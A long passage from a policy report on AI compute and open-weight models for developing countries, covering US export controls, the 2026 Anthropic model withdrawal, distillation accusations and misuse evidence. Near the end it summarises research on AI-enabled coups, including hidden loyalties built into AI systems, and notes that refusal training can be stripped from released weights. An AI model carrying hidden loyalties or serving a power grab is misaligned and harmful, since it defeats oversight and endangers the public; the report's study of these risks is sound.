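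The group's next major text was the San Francisco Declaration, which India, the United States and eight other countries signed on 15 November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the partners agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The text covers software, materials and technical knowledge, and the energy, communications, ports and logistics that AI infrastructure needs. An accompanying announcement proposes five areas of work, including innovation policy and supply-chain cooperation. However, Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology.

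Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on the same day that BIS released the rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent there, so membership does not protect a country from new controls. Membership may still help a country raise a complaint or resolve a delayed shipment. BIS probably left India off the list because it saw less risk of diversion there, not because India had joined Pax Silica.

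Joining Pax Silica also complicates India's plans to share compute, because a country in an American-led security group has to be careful about whom it admits to its data centres. China, Russia and Iran endorsed the summit declaration alongside India, and opening MAITRI to all three would be awkward for a Pax Silica member. India could avoid the problem by limiting MAITRI's compute to developing countries that are not under a US embargo, but that would also exclude Sudan and Somalia. It could also offer their universities small amounts of computing time, since the new limit on remote access allows this.

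### The G42–Cerebras supercomputer

At the summit, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 announced that it would build an AI supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chipmaker. The partners include an Abu Dhabi university for AI and C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre. They plan to keep the data in India under Indian rules and to offer the machine to researchers, startups and government bodies.

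The new machine's planned speed is 8 exaflops. Cerebras uses the low-precision arithmetic suited to AI, so this figure is not comparable with TOP500 speeds, which are measured in high precision. On paper, it would match roughly 8,000 H100s, or about a fifth of India's pool. Under the AI Diffusion rule, the machine would have used about 16% of India's national cap unless G42 had obtained validation.

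The project gives India a second foreign partner and an alternative to Nvidia, but it still leaves India dependent on the United States, because Cerebras is subject to the same export law as Nvidia. G42 also needs American licences for advanced chips at its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which is in group D:4. It had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42 would have good reasons to cooperate if Washington objected to how someone was using the machine in India.

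### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Countries that rent access to models face a related risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government early access to new models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is still a licensing system in practice.

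The strongest Claude models were unavailable to foreign customers for nineteen days. A software company in Bengaluru that had begun to use one of them had to return to an older model or pay a competitor. Indian users were probably affected more than most, because Anthropic considers India its second-largest market for Claude.

The immediate harm was probably modest. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only on 9 June, and if those were the two models in question, few customers could have become reliant on them in three days. Older Claude models remained available. A similar order against a model that hospitals or tax offices had used for a year would do much more harm.

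Even so, the order exposed a risk that poorer countries have little power to manage. A foreign government can examine Anthropic's prices, security and terms of service before it signs a contract, but none of these can guarantee service if the US government intervenes. Contracts can require notice and help with switching, and a ministry can test a second model in advance. Model weights that a ministry has already downloaded would keep working if it has machines to run them on.

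This risk remains even though BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion rule in November and dropped the standing control on model weights. The Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did for one of Nvidia's chips in April 2025. Such letters can take effect immediately and without public consultation.

### The security case

The US government's main reason for the controls is military. In the AI Diffusion rule, BIS cited US intelligence assessments that advanced models could support weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help people without specialist training make weapons of mass destruction. Chips are practical to control because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. Model weights are harder to control because anyone who steals them can copy them around the world at once.

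Controls on China alone are easy to evade. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group in Washington, said that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face the new restrictions because they served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). Someone who accepts the controls on China therefore has good reason to accept some controls on third countries and on remote access.

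A cap on countries with no record of diversion is harder to justify. BIS wanted to let the middle group develop any model short of the frontier, so it set the limits for validated companies about twelve months behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to need. It hoped the delay would give the United States time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the technology spread. By this reasoning, keeping a country behind the frontier improves safety regardless of that country's conduct.

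American policy towards China has also weakened the security case. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. A US House committee reported in November 2026 that the administration had cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese technology companies despite the Pentagon's concerns, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so those approvals amount to more than five times the Biden administration's three-year cap for India.

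Washington seems to use chip controls partly for security and partly as a bargaining tool. It is hard to argue that 60,000 chips in Brazil would be an unacceptable danger when several times as many may go to companies in the country the controls are meant to restrain. Approved chips may not all be delivered, though, and a licence system at least lets officials refuse the most worrying buyers.

### Dependence on American permission

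Critics reply that the controls deepen the dependence that the Delhi proposals were supposed to reduce. A government that builds a computing centre commits itself for ten years or more and has to replace the chips about every five years. American policy changed in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026. A finance ministry in Jakarta therefore has to consider whether the licence it gets today will still be available when it replaces the chips, and a lender may charge more because of that uncertainty.

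Controls also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. The Commerce Department recognises this, since it launched the exports programme partly to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from America's adversaries. A country that considers American supply unreliable may prefer Chinese chips even if they are slower, and it may not switch back once its engineers are trained on them. China also wants political influence from its technology, so the country would be replacing dependence on America with dependence on China.

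This criticism is strongest for large national and regional projects. It is much weaker for small ones, because a research centre in Kenya or Ghana that needs 50 GPUs can import them without a licence. The centre's problems are the price of the chips, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers, which would remain if the United States abolished export controls. Abolition would not end dependence on Nvidia either, because that comes from the quality of its chips and software as well as from the law.

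Governments that want to pool compute could reduce the risk by considering the licence rules when they choose hosts. A hub in Kenya or South Africa could import advanced chips more easily than one in Egypt, and members elsewhere could use it remotely. A hub in Egypt or Indonesia might seek advance approval of its security, similar to the validation that BIS first opened to data centres in October 2024. The host would have to accept inspections and keep records of its users in return for a more predictable supply of chips. That could be reasonable for countries that already depend on American chips, provided the agreement protects users' data and gives the hub notice before Washington changes the terms.

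## Open-weight models as a shared resource

A government can keep using weights it has downloaded even if the US government blocks online access to AI models, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Weights are also easier to share through MAITRI than GPU-hours. Saurabh Garg said the platform's models would be open-source, and many such models are now available.

### What a download contains

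An open-weight model is a set of files that hold the trained parameters, with enough software to run them. Many people call this "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026), an article from Chinese state media, explains that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Strictly, open source requires more. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) gives the example of OLMo, whose American developer also publishes its source code and information about its training data, so that others can study and even rebuild the model.

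Munga also mistakenly writes that users of open-weight models get the full training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the best-known Chinese publishers of weights, do not release most of their training data.

Open-weight models still offer large gains. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that users can host such a model privately, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the compute. The developer can't alter or retire a user's copy. A hospital in Kampala could therefore summarise patient notes on its own machine without sending them abroad, and the model would behave the same way next year.

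Adaptation, or fine-tuning, means continuing to train a model briefly on new examples. A developer might show the model several thousand question-and-answer pairs in Luganda and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. Customers of a closed model can sometimes fine-tune it too, but only as far as its owner allows.

Downloading a model also saves the compute needed to train it. Mistral, a French company, trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is nearly 6 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Shikoh Gitau thinks all of Africa needs in a year.

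Without the training data, however, a user can't check what the model was trained on or rebuild it with better Wolof text. The model also has no information about events after its training. A country that depends on Qwen can keep the version it has, but it will get a newer one only if Alibaba decides to publish it. Epoch AI, an American research group, lists several of the stronger Qwen models as available only through Alibaba's own service.

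### "Where appropriate"

The summit declaration does not call for open weights, and its passage on AI resources mentions neither open weights nor open source. Its only reference to either is under economic growth, where the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs says that "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems spread and adapt across sectors.

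An application is a program built around a model. A clinic's app could have open code but still send every question to a closed American model, and it would stop working if the company withdrew that model. "Other accessible AI approaches" could include a cheap subscription. "Where appropriate" leaves the decision to each endorser, and the sentence as a whole is an observation that contains no request to publish anything.

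Some qualification was sensible, because few governments would want the weights of a very dangerous model on the internet. But the endorsers could have favoured publishing models well behind the frontier, or models that governments had paid for. India does not require the teams it subsidises to release their weights, so stronger wording would have committed it to changing its own scheme.

### Serving a trillion parameters

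Weights that are free to download still have to fit into the memory of expensive chips. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but they can compress a finished model to 4 bits per parameter, usually with a modest loss of quality. Four bits is half a byte, so a trillion-parameter model compressed this way takes up 500 gigabytes.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Seven could barely hold the weights, but data centres normally install H100s in servers of eight, and the model needs the extra memory to store the text of every conversation in progress. Eight chips running all year use 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours.

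| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | H100s in practice | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1 | 8,760 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 8 | 70,080 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 8 | 70,080 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 | 210,240 |

Renting 70,080 GPU-hours would cost about $120,000 at the lowest on-demand bid in India's GPU pool, or $70,000 after the subsidy. The same hours would cost about $256,000 at Tsado and Lee's price for chips owned and run in Africa. A health ministry could afford any of these sums, but most universities and startups could not. The service would also need engineers, and a second server if it had to keep running when the first broke down.

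Most very large models use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the computation they need but not the memory. Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, but the selection changes from one token to the next, so all trillion have to stay in memory.

Hosting a model yourself saves money only if people use it heavily. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.6 cents. Running the same model on 24 H100s at the unsubsidised Indian price costs about $357,000 a year, which would buy nearly 60 million such answers from Moonshot, or 163,000 a day. A national farming service might reach that number, but a district hospital would not and would have to justify its own server on grounds of privacy or reliability.

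A cheaper option is to rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. Many companies can serve the same model, subject to its licence, so a ministry could rent from one in Mumbai and switch to one in Johannesburg if the price rose. The ministry would still need a host, but no single company could cut off its access to the model.

Small models are the realistic choice for many users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A university department could run a model the size of Gemma 4 31B and fine-tune it on one or two servers.

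### Who publishes the strongest weights

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, also publish large models.

The Western alternatives are recent. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October and presented it as the best open-weight model for coding. K3.1 Pro came out about a week later. Amazon (2026) released its own model, Ergo, on 1 December with a comparison in which K3.1 Pro beat Large 4 on every benchmark. Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model on most of those tests. K3.1 Pro beat it on eight of the nine public tests, but Ergo won all three private tests, which Amazon built from work in its own businesses.

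Ergo may also be awkward for outsiders to run at first because Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

Indian developers work on a smaller scale. Sarvam AI said at the summit that it would open-source its models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. In November the government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model that an Indian team trained from scratch under the IndiaAI Mission. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes one component, IndicShift, as open-source but does not say whether anyone can download the models. IndicShift represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 shared letters. Its developers report that Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens with it than with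 OpenAI's tokeniser, which would remove much of the extra cost of using AI in Tamil or Bengali. Other countries whose languages share features across several scripts could try the same idea.

Developers can build on each other's open models. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) reports that AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, made the Hindi model Airavata by fine-tuning an earlier Sarvam model. Sarvam had started from Meta's Llama 2. Neither Indian team had to pay for Llama 2's training or ask Meta to improve its Hindi.

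### How far behind the closed models they are

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. US government tests suggest a longer lag. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which dates from June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

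By late October the gap had almost closed on one popular measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other American flagships at 53, Willison reported. Results on particular tasks are much less even. These are the best scores from each group in Amazon's comparison:

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
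|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| GDPval-AA (public, professional work) | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | 20.5 | 72.6 |

Open-weight models match closed ones on some well-known public tests but fall far behind on long projects. CAISI found a similar gap with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI kept private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, so a government choosing a model should try it on its own unpublished tasks.

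For many public services, a delay of several months hardly matters. A model that could answer questions about maize diseases in May is still useful in December, and its skill in the local language will matter more than its general ranking. An agency that wanted AI to do a week of software work unsupervised would lose much more by choosing open weights.

### Use in Africa and Asia

Developers outside China have adopted these models quickly. Munga reports more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 83,000 for Google's models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads over the preceding year. Downloads and derivative counts are poor measures of use, because automated systems may download the same file many times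 and many derivatives are experiments that nobody else runs.

A South Korean think tank examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts uploaded to Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on South Korean ones (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. Ma writes for Chinese state media, but the numbers come from South Korean sources. South Korea has capable AI companies of its own, so developers there had domestic alternatives to Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme likewise chose Qwen in 2025 as the base for a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages.

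In Kenya, cost and a shortage of GPUs drive the choice of model. Michael Michie, who runs the startup EverseTech, told Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that most of his clients pick a Chinese model, and that models needing less compute are easier to run on the country's few GPUs. Sentai Simons, co-developer of the document tool JibuDocs, valued being able to train a model further on a company's own data. Xinhua had an obvious interest in finding satisfied customers, but these reasons fit the other evidence on African compute.

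Developers could easily switch between open-weight models. The Ugandan language model Sunflower uses the Chinese model Qwen 3, but its developer turned to Google's Gemma for newer work, Munga reports. Gemma's small models cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run, and could fit on phones and handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers and would consider a competitive American product on the same terms.

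### China's offer to other countries

The Chinese government has made open-weight models part of its diplomacy. In July, Xinhua described the new models as a way to close a global "intelligence gap" for less developed nations, and contrasted them with a closed Western approach that concentrates the benefits in a few companies. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) discusses open weights as one part of the rivalry between the United States and China for influence.

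China had been courting the same audience at the UN. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, adopted in July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Both initiatives resemble the Delhi proposals in purpose.

Chinese companies have given poorer countries more than the Charter has in one respect, because anyone can download Kimi or DeepSeek today. But the companies released these models for commercial reasons, since free weights attract developers, some of whom later pay for the hosted version or for cloud services. A company that no longer needed the publicity could stop releasing weights, and no Chinese commitment obliges it to continue.

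The Chinese government can't switch off a copy of a model that a ministry runs on its own machines, but it does influence what Chinese developers train their models to say. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the state's political line, and Chinese models often give evasive or slanted answers about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Fine-tuning can correct some of this bias. The bias hardly matters for crop advice, but an education ministry choosing an AI history tutor would need to test for it.

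### The accusation of distillation

In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model, usually a weaker one, on its answers. A developer might collect a million solutions to programming problems from Claude and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer would get much of the benefit of Anthropic's research without seeing Claude's weights.

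In their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. But they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models in breach of the owners' terms, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

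China's commerce ministry called the US allegations about AI distillation groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which according to Epoch AI were released in August and September 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so that data could have shaped only the last stage of training.

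These problems make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, harder to accept on the published account. Distillation also can't explain how Chinese teams learned to train models with trillions of parameters on restricted hardware. The problems don't clear the companies, though, because distillation is common enough to make large-scale copying plausible, and intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

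Copying by Chinese companies has so far helped startups in cities like Nairobi, because it brings some of the capability of expensive closed models to free open-weight ones. If American companies block this copying, the best open-weight models may fall further behind closed models. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An honest customer that suddenly sends many requests, for example to translate a national archive, could come under suspicion and unknowingly receive worse answers.

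### What the evidence on misuse shows

The early debate focused on marginal risk. In 2024 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that the danger of releasing a model is the harm it adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and earlier models. They proposed comparing the threat before and after release, given existing defences. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this, so the evidence for restricting open models was weak. A US Commerce Department report reached a similar conclusion that July and recommended monitoring instead of restrictions.

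The test remains useful, but developers can miss gradual increases if they apply it to one release at a time. Each new model may add only a little to the last, so every release passes even if the total increase over two years is large.

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case for misuse. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming a determined misuser would do the same. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology it did slightly better than other open models, but did not advance the open frontier much. These results were reassuring about gpt-oss but are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, since the best open-weight models were already well ahead of gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index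 by April.

Most of the newer evidence concerns hacking. UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a month later Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks, like those of many public bodies in poorer countries.

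AISI estimated that open-weight models match the hacking ability of the leading closed models after 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the delay at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two estimates overlap, and they don't establish that the delay is still shrinking. By either estimate, defenders have about half a year between a closed model gaining a new ability and a similar one becoming available without the owner's controls. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Organisations that take months to install updates will be more exposed.

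Safeguards in released models are weak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when CAISI gave it attack-development tasks without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, although CAISI measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. More importantly, anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusal training. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but this figure applies only to the version Mistral published.

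This evidence shows what the models could do, but it doesn't measure how often criminals use them or how much damage they have caused. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced ahead of the Delhi summit, took a similarly mixed view in February 2026. It found that open-weight models bring significant benefits, particularly to people with fewer resources. But it also found that developers can't recall them, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when they are used outside monitored systems.

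### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

It is hard to extract information from a model that never learned it. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions trained models on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models lost no measurable general ability, and they resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added only after training.

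The method has limits. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information supplied in the question. Filtering is also harder for hacking than for biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) considered the company's account of how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks unusually frank, but pointed out that outsiders could not check the company's figures until the weights were public. The weights cannot be withdrawn at that point if the reduction proves easy to reverse, so outside testers should try to restore the ability before the weights are released.

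### Between closed and open

Developers have several options besides keeping a model closed and publishing everything at once:

| Option | What users get | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Use over the internet, limited adaptation | Monitor use, repair safeguards, withdraw the model |
| Weights for selected hosts, under contract | Local hosting and some adaptation | Inspect hosts and end contracts, but not undo a leak |
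| Hosted access first, weights later | Full control after a delay | Fix whatever testers find before publication |
| A smaller or filtered model | Full control of a less capable model | Keep the strongest version back |
| All weights at once | Full control immediately | Publish a better version |

Mistral and Moonshot both delayed releasing their models' weights. Franzen reported that Mistral allowed about three weeks for testing by developers, security experts and government authorities. Moonshot waited about twelve days. Both periods are short compared with the months that defenders may need. Mistral also kept training Large 4 during the test period, raising its score on one coding benchmark from 28% to 41%. The published model was therefore considerably more capable than the one testers had started with. A staged release works better if the developer stops changing the model before the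 final tests.

Licences can't replace these precautions, because a criminal will ignore the terms. Mistral and Moonshot both use their own licences, which a ministry's lawyers should read before the ministry builds a service on the models.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a good reason for caution, but how much this matters depends on the model. A model that is no better at hacking or biology than existing open models adds little risk, and withholding it would deprive universities and clinics of something useful. If a model would clearly be the most dangerous one available for download, releasing it too early is a worse mistake than making users wait a few extra months.

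Those months of delay would harm poorer countries less than it might seem. Few organisations there can run a model with trillions of parameters, and the Ugandan developer moved to smaller models by choice. Discounted hosted access could meet much of the remaining need during that time. A stronger objection to delays is that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model the next week. Delays would work best if the main developers in China, Europe and the United States agreed on the same tests, and they could start from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

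If a developer won't publish a model's weights, a shared hub could contract with the developer to install them at a data centre in Kenya or India. Members could then process private records there without sending them to the United States. The hub would have to protect the weights against theft, and the developer would probably insist on the right to end the arrangement. Members would therefore still need an open-weight model on the same machines, tested and ready to replace it.

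## Whether wide access to AI makes the world safer

The Delhi working group was worried that too few people and organisations have AI, whereas developers who delay publishing a model's weights do so because people could misuse some of its abilities. In its issue note, the Government of India listed "reducing systemic risks due to concentration" among the benefits of wider access. It also expected sharing to "enhance collective resilience" and to strengthen supply chains. The note gives no evidence for these claims and does not mention the misuse of AI or racing between developers.

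Writers outside the summit have made the argument more fully, through three separate claims: that depending on a few suppliers is dangerous in itself, that societies defend themselves better when many people can use and study AI, and that countries without AI expertise cannot help oversee it. Only the claim about suppliers appears clearly in the summit's documents. In the issue note, "resilience" refers more to economies and supply chains than to defence against attack. The summit came closest to the oversight claim when its working group on safe and trusted AI proposed a shared repository of testing tools, which Singh and colleagues call the AI Safety Commons.

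### Depending on a few suppliers

Organisations that share a supplier can all fail on the same day. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If thousands of clinics, banks and tax offices used the same AI model, a flaw in it could do similar damage, and a criminal who learned how to manipulate the model could try the same method on all of them. If users were split equally among three unrelated models, a fault in one would affect a third of them. The average user would see just as many faults, but could switch to another model while theirs was being fixed.

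The supplier's government can also cut off access. After the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, raised the matter with American officials in Washington. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He received an assurance that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", which does not help countries that Washington does not trust. The Indian government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, as Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

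The June order is good evidence that concentrated supply is a risk. But wider access reduces that risk only if it adds suppliers. If ten thousand more clinics signed up to the same American model, a failure would do more damage. A new data centre in Nairobi would protect Kenyan users against a cut undersea cable, but it would still depend on Nvidia and US export law. Open-weight models that many companies can host do more to spread the risk.

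### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Before the summit, Indian officials were also concerned about the concentration of power in AI, according to Independent Directors Databank (2026). *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize control of a country. So far, anyone attempting this has needed many people's help. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would need help from far fewer people.

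Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup using AI. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy that nobody else could counter. Their remedies include forbidding AI systems from helping with coups, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the same abilities.

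Shared access in this sense means that bodies able to check one another, such as a legislature, the courts and rival companies, all have capable AI, not that everyone does. The Delhi proposals would share resources between states, which might make it harder for one country or company to dominate the rest, but each government could still withhold the best systems from its own parliament. The danger also comes from AI far more capable than anything a pool of a few hundred GPUs could produce, so cheap compute for African researchers would hardly affect it.

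### Many defenders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few actors, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open weights.

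They object partly on practical grounds. The cost of building a given capability keeps falling, so more people can afford it and enforcement gets harder. If safety depends on a few companies keeping control, a single leak can defeat it. They also think the model is a poor place to stop misuse, because it seldom has enough context. A marketing team and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email. Spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments have a better chance of catching the fraud, and countries need people who understand AI to build and run these defenses.

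This argument is weakest in assuming that slow adoption gives society time. Hospitals and ministries do take years to change how they work, but criminals have no procurement rules and can use a new tool on the day it appears, so slow adoption by institutions may give criminals a lead. The tools are also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

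Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that dangerous abilities will spread but wants to use the delay before they do. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner observes that the first model with a new ability is expensive to build, and that the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies could use to repair software, train staff and warn the public. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare.

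Software suits this approach because one repair can protect everyone, provided they install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency had secretly exploited until its tool was stolen. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool to disrupt hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide, until a researcher found a kill switch. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the attack as a lesson for governments facing AI-assisted hacking. Supporters of wide access can point out that official secrecy failed and an outsider stopped the attack, but many organisations had not installed a repair that had been available for two months. A country where repairs often go uninstalled may get more protection from hiring system administrators than from GPU-hours.

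Companies that publish open models also claim security benefits. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) argues that openness lets people work together to secure and inspect AI. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says open-weight models help more organisations examine their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument is good for a ministry that relies on a twenty-year-old payroll program no security company has studied. Yet Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

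### When defence would come too late

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies against which resilience would fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from glass, metal and an electric current. A tiny share of people would have used them, and cities could not have been rebuilt fast enough.

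In such a case, the risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 0.005% with 50 holders and 63% with a million. Vetting the 50 would lower their risk further, but nobody can vet a million people who have downloaded a file.

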